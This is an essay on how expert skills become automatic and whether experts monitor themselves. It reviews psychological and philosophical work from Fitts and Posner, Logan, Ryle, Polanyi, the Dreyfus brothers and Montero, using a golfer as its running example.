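# Expert skill without self-monitoring, and what it shows about self-knowledge in capable AI

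## How skills become automatic, and what self-monitoring means

Expert skill is the ability to do a task reliably well after long practice, whether the task is typing, playing the violin, reading a chess position or holing a putt. Psychologists have studied how people acquire it since the nineteenth century, and two of its features also interest philosophers. The first is automaticity, which means that practised processes tend to run quickly, with little attention and without step-by-step intention. The second is tacit knowledge, which skilled people often show in their performance but cannot fully put into words.

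A golfer who has holed thousands of short putts may not be able to say much about how she does it. When a friend asks, she says she looks at the line, takes a practice swing and hits the ball. Pressed for more, she mentions keeping her wrists still, but she isn't sure that she does. Describing her putt may even make her worse at it. Flegal and Anderson, in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, found that the more skilled golfers in their study putted worse after describing a putt in detail. But psychologists disagree about how much a good player thinks. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, asked golfers to think aloud, and compared the view that advanced skill needs less thought with a rival view that it relies on more.

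Her case raises the questions of whether experts perform best when they do not watch themselves and, if so, whether that would show that a capable AI can lack knowledge of itself. The answers depend on what "automatic" and "watching oneself" mean, and people have used each term in several senses.

### Stages of learning

The classical accounts start from a model of learning that the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner published in 1967. Wulf describes its three stages in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals*. In the cognitive stage, the learner tries different strategies, attends to each step and sometimes talks herself through the movement. Her movements are slow, abrupt and inconsistent. By the associative stage, she has learned the basic pattern and makes subtler adjustments. Her results vary less, and parts of the movement run without conscious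 control, which frees her attention for other things. She reaches the autonomous stage after extensive practice. Her movements are then fluent and accurate, use little muscular energy and need little or no attention.

*C-SMB 2.0*, a review of research on how people learn sequences of movements, describes the model as a loose interpretation of everyday observations and data on aimed movements. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, object that it describes learners from the outside without giving a mechanism, and that it puts all learning on a single track. They imagine a tennis player who reasons about how her wrist affects the ball while also drawing on memories of old badminton classes and adjusting, without noticing, to the weight of a new racquet. Both objections seem right. The stages are useful names for how a learner looks at different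 times, but calling a golfer "autonomous" doesn't show that she has stopped thinking.

Evidence on that point comes mostly from dual-task experiments, in which people perform a skill together with a second task. If the second task is counting backwards, which takes up attention, the golfer will putt as well as before only if her putting needs little of that attention. The second task can also direct attention to the skill, as when she has to report a detail of her swing. *From stiffness to automaticity*, a 2026 study of older adults who learned to juggle, used the dual-task method to test for automaticity. Four weeks of training changed how participants controlled their posture, but the new way still took cognitive effort, so the researchers placed them in the associative stage.

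If a golfer in a dual-task experiment can putt while counting, she does not need to attend to her stroke, but this doesn't show that attending to it would hurt her putting. One such result also doesn't prove that putting takes no attention of any kind, because putting and counting may draw on different mental resources.

### Automatic and controlled processing

On the usual account, beginners need so much attention because they run the skill through working memory, the small store where people hold and work on their current thoughts. In *Choking under pressure*, Yu (2015) describes a novice as following rules that she can state, one step at a time, in working memory. With practice, her knowledge comes to guide the movement quickly and without working memory, and she can no longer put it into words very well.

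Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, built a general theory around this limit. They used the older name, short-term store, for what they described as both a temporary place for information that matters now and a work space for deciding and thinking. A lot can enter it at once, but only a little stays for more than a few seconds. In their theory, a controlled process is a temporary sequence of steps that needs the person's attention every time it runs. People can set one up quickly and change it easily, but they can rarely run two together. An automatic process is a sequence that a particular input nearly always sets off, without needing attention. It takes a lot of training to develop and is then hard to suppress or alter. The input includes the setting, so a red light makes a driver brake but makes the same person on foot stop or look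 for traffic.

Shiffrin and Schneider traced the change from controlled to automatic processing in four people who searched for letters. Before each trial, a participant saw four consonants to look for. Twenty displays of two letters each then appeared for 200 milliseconds apiece. The targets always came from one set of nine consonants and the other letters from a different nine, an arrangement called consistent mapping. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. The experimenters later swapped the two sets. Detection dropped well below its level before any training, and people needed about 2,100 trials to return to 90%, against about 900 the first time. The change to automatic processing required consistent mapping. When a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, search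 stayed difficult and grew harder with every item added.

The participants' own reports are more relevant to the golfer, because they suggest that awareness of the procedure faded as the skill improved and returned when it broke down. For roughly the first 600 trials, participants described deliberate, effortful rehearsal of the target letters. After that, they gradually stopped noticing any rehearsal. When the swap ruined their performance, they tried various methods and ended up rehearsing again. This evidence comes from four people looking at letters, which is very different from putting, but few experiments show the pattern so clearly.

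Shiffrin and Schneider also explain why people may not notice the steps of an automatic sequence. Each step may be active for only milliseconds. Unless the person directs attention to it, or the sequence itself draws attention, the information is immediately lost from the short-term store, and the person may not know that anything happened. Some controlled processes, which they call veiled, also run too fast for introspection, such as the rapid comparison of one remembered item after another, so they do not equate "controlled" with "conscious". A golfer's inability to report a step therefore does not by itself show that the step is automatic.

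Speed, low effort, lack of intention and lack of awareness do not always occur together. Researchers have found limits of attention even in tasks generally considered automatic. Toner, Montero and Moran (2015), in *The perils of automaticity*, conclude that automaticity comes in degrees and that a performer can have too much of it. For example, a golfer may swing the putter automatically but choose the line of the putt deliberately.

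### Practice as a stock of memories

Saying that attention withdraws with practice doesn't explain what the person has learned. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, addressed this problem by proposing that automatic performance is a kind of remembering. A child who cannot yet add works out 4 + 3 by counting. Counting is the child's algorithm, a general method that is slow but reliable and works for every sum. After enough practice, the child stops counting and recalls 7.

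The theory rests on three assumptions. Attending to something is enough to store a memory of it, though perhaps a poor one. Attending to it again is enough to start retrieving whatever went with it before. The mind stores each encounter separately, so fifty attempts at 4 + 3 leave fifty memories, each with its own goal, interpretation and response. When the sum turns up again, retrieval of all these memories and counting start together, and the first to finish determines the response.

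Practice speeds up performance by adding memories. Individual retrievals don't get faster, but the more memories there are, the more likely it is that one will be retrieved unusually quickly.

The arithmetic is simple if retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, the pattern of waiting times for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment. Let the mean be 800 milliseconds, and add a fixed 300 for seeing the problem and making the response. The chance that one retrieval is still unfinished after *t* milliseconds is exp(−*t*/800). The chance that *N* independent retrievals are all unfinished is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, or exp(−*Nt*/800), which is again an exponential distribution, now with mean 800/*N*. The expected time for the whole response is therefore

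300 + 800/*N* milliseconds.

This time is 1,100 milliseconds after one practice trial, 380 after ten, and 308 after a hundred. The nine trials after the first reduce it by 720 milliseconds, and the next ninety reduce it by only 72. This matches the familiar pattern in which people improve a lot at first and then more and more slowly. The standard deviation of the retrieval part is also 800/*N*, so it falls from 800 milliseconds to 80 and then to 8.

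This case is simplified, and Logan says where it departs from real data. Measured learning curves are usually flatter. With a different distribution of retrieval times, the gain might follow the square root of *N*. The same learner would then take about 553 milliseconds after ten trials and need a hundred trials to reach 380 milliseconds. People also fail to store or retrieve some encounters, which leaves fewer memories in the race. The formula also omits the algorithm. If counting takes as long on average as one retrieval, it still finishes first half the time when there is one memory, and about one time in eleven when there are ten.

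Logan tested the idea partly by having people decide whether four-letter strings were words. Some strings were repeated across blocks, while others were always new. Responses sped up more for the repeated strings, as expected if people learn particular answers. A general improvement in judging words would have sped up responses to new strings just as much.

*Motor control for instance* extends the theory to bodily actions such as moving a hand or placing the feet, and it could naturally be extended to putting. A four-foot putt with a slight break to the left would call up memories of similar putts, and the one retrieved first would determine the stroke. But no two putts are quite the same, and Logan himself expects little transfer to unfamiliar cases, so a good golfer on an unfamiliar green is harder for the theory to explain than a child doing sums. Tsay and colleagues argue that stored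 pairs of situation and response might account for an expert's accuracy and efficiency, but not for the flexibility that is equally part of expertise.

In Logan's theory, retrieval is a single step, so where the golfer relies on it, she has no intermediate steps to report. If he is right about even part of her skill, her answer to her friend could be vague without her having overlooked anything. She may still be able to teach, since the old algorithm stays available (adults can still add by counting), but she would be teaching a beginner's method, which may not be what she just did.

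### What the golfer can know about herself

Self-monitoring is checking one's own performance while it happens. It may be conscious or not, and it may be aimed at movements, results or the plan. A person can easily monitor one of these and not another. Logan imagines a driver so deep in conversation with a visiting scholar that they arrive at the office instead of the restaurant. The driver handled the car well enough but did not check the plan. Toner and colleagues give the example of a musician who misses a turning point in a piece and is likely to know it at once, even when the audience hears nothing wrong. Drawing on the psychologist James Reason, they add that slips can come from a missed check and also from attention at the wrong moment in an automatic sequence. Saying that an expert does not monitor herself is therefore not very informative unless one specifies what she does not monitor.

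Self-monitoring happens during a performance, but a performer's self-knowledge also includes things she could tell someone the next day. Four kinds of self-knowledge need to be distinguished here.

Knowledge of mechanism is knowledge of what the neurons and muscles do. The golfer has almost none. She cannot say which nerve cells fire as she draws the putter back or how hard each muscle in her forearm pulls. She could not say this as a beginner either, so becoming an expert did not cause her ignorance. Most people lack this knowledge, and a physiologist who plays golf has more of it from books, not from introspection.

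Knowledge of procedure is knowledge of the steps, such as reading the slope, choosing a spot to aim at, setting the feet, and taking the putter back a certain distance. A person can know a procedure without knowing the physics that makes it work. Tsay and colleagues describe a cyclist who can say how she leans into a fast turn but not why leaning keeps her upright. The golfer probably knows the larger steps and is unsure of the finer ones, such as what her wrists do. Knowledge of procedure fades in the letter-search experiment, and most of the disagreement about experts is over how much of it they keep. Mechanism and procedure together make up a performer's workings, the processes that produce the behaviour.

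Another kind of self-knowledge is knowing how well one is doing and what one can do. Our golfer may feel that she has pulled the ball left before it has rolled a foot, and she knows that she holes most putts from four feet and few from thirty. Practice should sharpen this knowledge, if Tsay and colleagues are right that an expert is well placed to tell whether an error came from misjudging the situation, choosing the wrong action or carrying out the right one badly. But people can also lack such knowledge while their skill grows. The patient H.M., who had severe amnesia after brain surgery, got better at drawing in a mirror over several sessions, with no memory of having done it before. His case shows that someone can gain a skill without remembering how he acquired it. It doesn't show skill without thought, because he may still have used deliberate strategies within each session.

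Situational facts are facts about what the agent is, who oversees it and what circumstances it is in. The golfer knows that she is a person playing golf, that this is the last hole of a tournament, that she is one shot behind and that an official is watching. She can know all this without knowing what her wrists are doing, and nothing in the theories of Fitts and Posner, Shiffrin and Schneider or Logan implies that she loses this knowledge as her stroke becomes automatic. Choking, which means performing worse than usual when good performance matters more, even seems to depend on such knowledge, because a player who didn't know that the putt mattered would have no reason to be nervous.

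## The view that experts perform best without thinking about their actions

Many coaches would tell the golfer to stop worrying about her wrists and just hit the ball. Philosophers and psychologists have defended similar advice, but their claims vary widely in strength. The weakest is that experts don't need to think about how they carry out an action. A stronger claim is that thinking about it makes them worse. The strongest is that experts have no representation of what they do, meaning that nothing in their minds stands for the goal, the situation or the rules they once followed.

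Someone can accept the weak claim and reject the other two. Many philosophers call all three "anti-intellectualism". Bermúdez's *Automaticity, control, and the perils of distraction* defines this as the view that automatic processes produce skilled action without any higher-order mental processes. The shared name makes it easy to offer evidence for the weak claim as if it supported the others.

### Ryle's regress

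The best argument for the weak claim comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he attacked what he called the prevailing doctrine about intelligence, which holds that an action is intelligent only because the person also considers some proposition about how to act, such as a rule or a maxim, and lets it guide her.

At least one intelligent act has to happen without the person first considering a rule. If every intelligent act required this, a chess player who makes a clever move must have considered a rule before making it. But she could have done that stupidly, for instance by picking a rule that has nothing to do with the position. To consider it cleverly, she must first have cleverly considered another rule, about which rules to consider, and so on without end, so she could never move. Ryle compares her to someone trying to borrow money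 in a world where nobody has any.

Once she has the right rule in mind, she still has to apply it. Ryle imagines a clever player who tells a stupid one every tactic and maxim he can think of. The stupid player learns them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

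Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes from the regress that people must be able to use at least some skills without guidance from instructions. That is enough for the weak claim, but it doesn't identify the skills. Perhaps the golfer follows instructions for most of her stroke, and applying them is the only skill she uses without further instructions.

Ryle did not make the strong claim. He wrote that a skilled person can recite the rules to himself but need not, and that it is always possible in principle to state why he tends to succeed. In his later book *The Concept of Mind*, he refused to call a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, however flawless its tricks. He came closest to the strong claim when he compared rules with spectacles, which people look through and not at. Someone who keeps looking at his spectacles shows that he is having trouble seeing through them,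 but in this example the trouble causes the looking rather than resulting from it.

The regress doesn't support the strongest claim either. It concerns acts of considering, which happen at a particular moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that it is not an argument against the view that inner states of grasping a proposition distinguish intelligent behaviour from other behaviour. The golfer might have lasting knowledge of her stroke that guides her without her ever thinking about it.

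### Polanyi on relying and attending

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives a reason why thinking about a skill might spoil it. He distinguishes focal awareness, which people have of whatever they are attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which they have of whatever they rely on to attend to something else. A blindfolded person learning to use a stick at first feels it jerk against his hand. With practice, he begins to feel the objects at the far end, still relying on the jerks but no longer attending to them.

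Polanyi's best-known example, in *Personal Knowledge*, is a pianist who becomes confused and may have to stop when he shifts his attention from the piece to what his fingers are doing. Polanyi thought the movements have meaning for the player only as parts of the music, and lose it when he attends to them separately. He suggests trying this with a word. When someone says "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of their lips and tongue, the meaning fades and finally disappears.

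He concluded that the two kinds of awareness exclude each other. He argued that attending exclusively to something in itself means not relying on it for a further purpose, and nobody can rely on a thing and not rely on it at the same time. This is true, but only of exclusive attention. A pianist who gives his left hand a moment's thought is still relying on it to play the piece. Whether a little attention does a little harm has to be settled by experiments on attention, not by logic.

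Polanyi also thought experts know more about their actions than people who cite his pianist example might expect. He wrote that swimmers and cyclists know the muscular acts that make up their skill but cannot tell what they are. He thought that studying movements one by one could help in training, and that taking a thing apart could deepen a person's understanding of it if she then put it back together. He also held that subsidiary awareness could be conscious or unconscious. He described a skier racing downhill as intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, though unable to state the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, he cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

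### The five stages of the Dreyfus brothers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, turned the idea into a theory of how people learn. They wrote the first version, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, with money from the US Air Force. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, sets out the later version, in which the learner goes through these stages:

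| Stage | What the learner goes by | How the learner arrives at a goal | How the learner arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features that need no experience to recognise | Has no overall plan | Works it out from rules |
| Advanced beginner | Also patterns learned from examples | Has no overall plan | Works it out from rules and maxims |
| Competent | The features and patterns that matter to the plan | Chooses it | Works it out |
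| Proficient | Whatever stands out as important | Sees it at once | Works it out |
| Expert | Whatever stands out, with finer distinctions | Sees it at once | Sees it at once |

A novice driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten, and stalls if he does so on a hill. The advanced beginner changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, which he could learn only from examples. He now notices so much that driving exhausts him. The competent driver copes by choosing what to focus on. When she leaves a motorway on a curved ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, decides that she is going too fast, and then has to choose between easing off the accelerator and braking. The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast and has to think only about what to do, while the expert brakes without thinking about that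 either.

Stuart Dreyfus explains that goals become obvious before actions do because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, and so learning the reactions takes more experience. The expert has divided situations that call for the same plan into smaller classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

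Emotion also contributes to the change. A competent performer has chosen the plan herself and can't blame a bad result on the rules she was given, so failure hurts and success delights her. The brothers believed that people become experts only if they let these feelings sink in. Their evidence came from Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who avoided involvement stagnated. Performers also gradually stop using the rules. In *Getting Sophisticated*, Ivy (2023) says that, on such views, expert knowledge is like landing gear, which a plane needs for take-off and must then retract to fly smoothly.

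The brothers' view of self-monitoring changed. In 1980, their stages were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery, and everyone below mastery still monitored their own performance. Only a master, in moments of intense absorption, could stop paying conscious attention and put the energy spent on monitoring into the performance. By 2004, Stuart Dreyfus wrote that an expert normally doesn't calculate or solve problems, and "does not even think".

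The brothers' evidence came mainly from what performers said about their experience and from training manuals. They distrusted laboratory studies because people behave differently in them. They cite research on judges who followed the published guidelines on bail and sentencing when they knew they were in an experiment, but in court relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This is a fair worry, but if experts often can't say how they do what they do, their report that they do it without thinking is weak evidence too.

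One of these reports bears directly on the strong claim. Pilots told the brothers that once they are expert, they no longer feel that they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying. When a pilot suddenly reflects on what he is doing, he flies worse and realises, with some alarm, that he is controlling a complicated machine. The reflection may have spoiled his flying, or something may have gone slightly wrong first and made him reflect, as with the man and his spectacles.

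### The chess master who added numbers

The brothers did carry out one demonstration, in which they asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. His opponent was a slightly weaker master-level player. Stuart Dreyfus reports that Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games and that his play remained fluid and coordinated.

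The time limit left Kaplan little chance to compare moves, and the adding drew on whatever attention he had left. He couldn't get by on bad chess against a master-level opponent. So the result is some evidence that a very strong player can choose good moves without much deliberate analysis.

But Stuart Dreyfus describes no games between the two men without the adding, so nobody can tell how much it hurt Kaplan's play. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he could have played noticeably worse and still done well enough. It would also help to know how accurate his sums were, because a player who lets the adding slip at difficult moments has a second or two to think about the board. Adding is also mostly verbal, so he may still have been able to analyse the position by picturing it. *Chess and the conscious mind* argues that players deliberate consciously even in games that allow each of them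 one minute in total.

Even a better-controlled version would test only the weak claim, since adding, like counting while putting, takes attention away from the skill.

### How attention could break up a routine

Psychologists have proposed a mechanism for the strong claim. Fitts and Posner had already described its effect, writing that an expert golfer may find it unusually hard to "attain his natural swing" if someone calls his attention to his muscle movements before an important putt (quoted in Toner, Montero and Moran, *Considering the role of cognitive control in expert performance*).

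A beginning golfer putts in separate steps. She takes the putter back, starts it forward, keeps her wrists firm and follows through. Practice joins these steps into a single routine that runs to its end once she starts it. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, building on work by Richard Masters, proposed in 2001 that conscious control breaks the routine back into its steps. The golfer then has to start each step herself and time it to follow the one before. This is slower, loads her working memory and creates new chances for error between steps.

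Small errors at the joins between parts of a stroke add up. Suppose a player divides her stroke into four parts, with three joins between them, and mistimes each join once in fifty strokes, independently of the others. The chance that all three go well is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94, so roughly six strokes in a hundred would contain a fault that the routine would have avoided. The numbers are invented, but they show how a careful player could make her strokes worse even if she performs each part well.

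Psychologists have mostly used this view, called the explicit monitoring account, to explain why people fail under pressure. In Masters's version, which he calls reinvestment, a person under pressure goes back to the rules she learned as a beginner and uses them to control a movement that no longer needs them. A golfer who learned with few explicit rules should therefore have less to reinvest, and her performance should suffer less. In Beilock and Carr's version, paying attention to the steps is enough to harm performance.

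The mechanism is plausible, but it covers fewer cases than the advice not to think. It applies when a performer consciously controls the steps of a movement that normally runs as a unit. Choosing the line of a putt beforehand doesn't break up the stroke, and noticing the stroke without trying to control it might not either. It is also hard to see how the mechanism would apply to chess, since a player who thinks longer about a move isn't interrupting a timed sequence. The best explanation of how thinking harms performance therefore doesn't obviously extend to chess, the skill in the brothers' best demonstration.

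### Skill without representation

Hubert Dreyfus went further than any of these psychologists. In passages that Toner and colleagues quote, he wrote that "mindedness is the enemy of embodied coping" and that people store skills as "dispositions to respond to the solicitations of situations in the world", rather than as representations in the mind. On this view, experience has disposed the driver on the ramp to brake when she takes a curve too fast, without any stored rule about curves or inner picture of the right speed. According to *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise*, he held that absorbed experts perceive and respond to the world without concepts or propositional representations.

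He took much of this from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described what skilled activity is like for the person doing it. Their description may well be right, but a driver who notices no rules as she drives has not shown that her mind contains none. The stored memories in Logan's theory are representations by most definitions, and she could have thousands of them without noticing any.

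The Dreyfus brothers were more careful in 1980, when they conceded that no argument in principle rules out the brain storing experience as abstract rules. They said only that there was no experimental evidence that it does. Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Stuart Dreyfus discusses a study that found certain bursts of activity mainly in the medial temporal lobe of amateur chess players and more in the frontal and parietal cortex of grandmasters. The researchers thought that the grandmasters were retrieving "chunks", or familiar groupings of pieces, from memory. He replies that the data show only that the two groups use their brains differently. He is right, but then the data don't support the view that experts have no chunks either.

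What experts could know about themselves depends heavily on which view is correct. If Hubert Dreyfus is right, the golfer who can't describe her stroke has no inner description of it to find. On Logan's view, she has stored a great deal of information about past strokes but has trouble getting at it.

### Later defences

Critics have objected that experts do deliberate. The psychologist Fernand Gobet complained that the Dreyfus brothers had ignored decades of evidence that chess players search through possible moves, a charge that Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) answered. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, reply that such critics attack a caricature because they leave out a condition in the brothers' claim, which was that experts don't solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally".

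Rousse and Dreyfus describe two ways an expert may come to deliberate. In an unfamiliar situation, such as driving on the other side of the road in a foreign country, she may have no intuitive sense of what to do and fall back on rules like a beginner. They think this usually makes her perform worse for a time. Or she may have an intuition and try to improve on it, which they call perspectival deliberation. A chess player does this when she studies a part of the board that seems unimportant, in case it matters to her opponent.

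Their most striking example is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. Wagner Dodge, a foreman, was leading his team of firefighters uphill through tall grass with the flames gaining on them. He stopped, set fire to the grass ahead and told the men to lie down in the burnt patch. They thought he had gone mad and ran on. Dodge survived in the ashes, and thirteen of the others died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that he had been dimly aware of the grass as an obstacle and that, by attending to it, he came to see it as a way out. If this guess about his thinking is right, an expert saved his life by thinking about what he was doing, and the strong claim can't be true of all thought.

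Rousse and Dreyfus call a situation novel when no intuitive response occurs to the expert, or when those that occur turn out not to fit. If "normal" means "not novel" in this sense, the claim that experts don't deliberate in normal situations is close to true by definition. It is testable only if someone can say beforehand whether a situation is normal, as one can when the rules change or a player switches to a new kind of tennis racket. Rousse and Dreyfus also accept that the mind usually monitors performance to some extent and becomes quiet only in rare periods of peak performance, which is closer to the brothers' 1980 position than to the 2004 one.

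The philosopher Joshua Bergamin defends Hubert Dreyfus differently, in reply to Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer who argues that experts think while they perform. Bergamin divides a skill such as golf or ballet into small tasks, each lasting perhaps a second or two, and says the thinking happens between them. While crossing the stage, which she can do without effort, a dancer may tell herself that she will hold the next balance, but she doesn't think during the balance itself. As Ivy puts it, an instruction could start a series of actions that then flows automatically until the next instruction.

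Bergamin distinguishes expert performance from automatic action. Someone cycling home with her mind elsewhere is acting automatically. A jazz pianist improvising at his best is wholly absorbed in the playing and responds afresh to the moment. Bergamin calls such action spontaneous and holds that it involves awareness without concepts. He also allows for short cues, like the words a dancer whispers to herself mid-sequence, but thinks they hold her attention and don't direct her movements.

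Bergamin's distinction between absorption and absent-mindedness is useful, because an expert who isn't thinking about her movements may still be paying close attention to what she is doing. His argument about gaps is harder to assess. A golfer's thoughts about the wind clearly come before her swing. But if a dancer reports a thought in the middle of a difficult movement, Bergamin can always divide the movement further and place the thought between two of its parts, or at a higher level than a part that has become routine. To test his view, researchers would need to define in advance where each small task begins and ends, and find out what the performer was thinking during it without relying only on what she remembers afterwards.

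## The view that experts think about what they do

Bergamin's opponent, Barbara Montero, gave a talk in 2003 about how dancers sense the grace and power of their own movements. A philosopher in the audience, a keen golfer, asked whether focusing on what you are doing interferes with it. Montero told Richard Marshall in an interview that she had no good answer at the time. The philosopher reasoned that attention spoils performance, so good dancers can't be attending to their movements. Montero came to think that good dancers do attend to their movements, so attention can't always spoil performance. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether there is better evidence that experts attend to their movements or that attention spoils performance.

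Montero (2016) argues in *Thought in Action* that expert action is generally thoughtful, effortful and reflective, and that it ought to be.

### The two principles

She calls her target the just-do-it principle, which Holt quotes in full in *Thought in Action*, a review with the same title as the book. According to the principle, when experts are performing at or near their best and all is going well, they don't plan, predict, deliberate or reflect on themselves. They don't monitor their actions, apply concepts to them or consciously control them. They also don't try, make an effort, have a sense of self or act for a reason. Any of this would interfere with their performance, so they should avoid it.

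Montero separates the principle into a description of experts, a claim that thinking interferes, and a piece of advice. The description could be true of a golfer whom thinking wouldn't harm, and that golfer would have no reason to follow the advice.

Montero's own cognition-in-action principle holds that experts performing near their best frequently and consciously use some of these processes. On this view, the processes don't generally interfere with performance, and experts shouldn't generally avoid them.

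The two principles are not exact opposites. The just-do-it principle excludes everything on the list, so even a golfer who putts well while trying to hole the ball violates it. The cognition-in-action principle requires only some of the list, though it requires it often. Holt reports that Montero admits the difference may be one of emphasis. The just-do-it principle is also easy to reject, because even a psychologist who thinks a golfer shouldn't watch her wrists can agree that she should plan the shot. Planning and monitoring are both on the list, so evidence that golfers choose their clubs carefully supports the cognition-in-action principle without showing that they monitor their swings.

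Montero limits her claim to people who have done about ten or more years of deliberate practice and still passionately want to improve. She told Marshall that she doesn't dispute what Hubert Dreyfus says about opening doors or driving to work. She also doesn't think experts are conscious of everything they do. An athlete may focus on something as broad as speed or as narrow as the rotation of her hips, while she does the rest without attending to it.

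Holt objects that this definition excludes older experts who are only trying to slow their decline. The definition also makes Montero's principle more likely to hold, because people still trying to improve probably think more about how they perform than people who aren't. A violinist with superb technique and no wish to change it would be a good test of the principle, but by this definition she isn't an expert.

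### Thinking at speed

One objection is that experts often have no time to think. Montero answers it in *How Fast Can You Think?* with the case of a head nurse she calls Denise, who was on the triage desk of a large New York-area hospital. The hospital got a call that a pregnant woman with several gunshot wounds to the abdomen would arrive in three minutes. Denise activated a trauma alert and requested intubation, scans, anaesthesia and surgery. Because the patient was pregnant, she also asked for sonography and the labour and delivery team. She then coordinated the staff. Neither the mother nor the baby survived, though nothing in the story suggests that Denise decided badly.

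A reader of Montero's post replied that Denise was just recalling a protocol. That may be true of the scans and the surgery. Her call for the delivery team looks more like reasoning, since it responded to an unusual combination of facts, but a hospital could have a protocol for that too. Denise told the story afterwards, so we can't tell from it how much of her thinking was conscious at the time. Three minutes and the second or two of a golf swing can both be called "fast", but three minutes leaves time for a good deal of conscious thought.

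Montero also tested chess players under much tighter time limits. She asked four strong players, including a retired international master, to think aloud during games that allowed each side one minute in total. They all expected talking to slow them down. During the games, they talked rapidly and almost continuously about the moves they were considering. They beat slightly weaker opponents and lost to slightly stronger ones, as one would expect, and all felt they had played at least as well as usual.

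This is better evidence than a recollection, because the players spoke while they played. But there were only four of them, and Montero told Marshall that her test was too coarse to detect whether talking slowed them slightly. She also notes that speaking may have made them conscious of thoughts that would otherwise have stayed unconscious. The result is compatible with the demonstration in which Julio Kaplan played well while adding numbers. A master may be able to play well with little deliberation and also to deliberate, even aloud, without ruining his game.

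### Objections to the experiments

The laboratory evidence against Montero looks stronger at first. *Thought in Action* (O'Grady, 2016), a hostile review of Montero's book, describes an experiment in which skilled soccer players dribbled worse when they had to monitor which side of the foot had touched the ball, but not when they had to monitor spoken words. Less skilled players showed the opposite pattern.

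Montero replies that such tasks are not "ecologically valid", meaning that they differ too much from real play. Players in a match don't keep track of the sides of their feet in case a tone sounds. O'Grady calls this reply tendentious, but it reasonably limits what the experiment can show, since attending to one useless detail may hurt a player who could attend to her speed or rhythm without trouble. However, the reply doesn't fully account for the result, because listening for words on a tape is just as foreign to soccer and didn't harm the skilled players in the same way.

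This objection applies mainly to experiments that tell people which part of a movement to attend to. It is weaker when people choose what to say, as when golfers describe a putt in their own words. Still, few golfers would normally describe a putt in detail between strokes.

Montero also objects that the participants are often not elite. This objection is strongest against Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's jam study, which people often cite as evidence that thinking makes judgement worse. College students who explained their rankings of five jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only ranked them. Montero pointed out to Marshall that the tasters could also justify their choices, so the students may have done worse because nobody had trained them to think about jam. That is fair, but the study doesn't show that giving reasons helps the tasters.

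The same objection is weaker against the soccer experiment. The more skilled players did worse when they paid attention to their feet, and the less skilled ones did not, so if this attention doesn't hurt elite players, the trend must reverse somewhere above the skill level tested. Years of deliberate practice might teach people to watch their movements without disrupting those movements, but someone would have to show this with elite players.

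Montero also objects that little is at stake in a laboratory. This matters most for experiments on choking, because a small prize may not make anyone as nervous as the last hole of a tournament does. It matters less when researchers compare two kinds of attention. The soccer players had equally little to lose in both conditions, so low stakes alone can't explain why they did worse in one. But low stakes could have made the effect larger, since a player with a match to win might have ignored the tones and kept control of the ball.

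### What automatic performance costs

Toner and colleagues, including Montero, argue in *The perils of automaticity* that not thinking can also harm a performance. One of their examples is habit lag, in which an automatic response persists after it has stopped being appropriate. Fitts and Posner had heard of pilots who learned the controls of one cockpit, moved to another and reverted to their old habits in an emergency, with catastrophic results. In a 1975 experiment by Mannell and Duthie, people who had automatised a lever response kept making it against their own intentions when another task took up their attention. The participants in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter search had similar trouble when the targets changed.

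Performers can also fail to adapt because they have stopped paying attention. A mountain biker didn't watch their speed going into a drop and had a dangerous fall. An elite acrobat recalled telling himself that he was doing well and had almost finished, then relaxing and making an error. These stories are plausible, but people remember the times when relaxing led to a fall, and nobody counted how often performers relaxed without falling.

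Some other evidence is harder to classify. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked expert chess players to find the quickest checkmate in positions with a familiar solution in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were still looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the features of the board that mattered to the familiar one. Toner and colleagues count this as a drawback of automaticity, since the familiar pattern directed the players' attention without their noticing. But the players were also deliberating, and that didn't free their attention from the familiar pattern.

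Skilled dancers on a wobble board made more unwanted movements when told to try not to wobble than when told to hold the board steady. Toner and colleagues attribute this to an automatic process that monitors for failure and, under mental load, causes it. A defender of the just-do-it principle could equally attribute it to the conscious effort not to wobble. Toner and colleagues concede that Brown and Carr, in one of the few controlled studies, found no sign of the expected slips when people typed practised key sequences while remembering digits.

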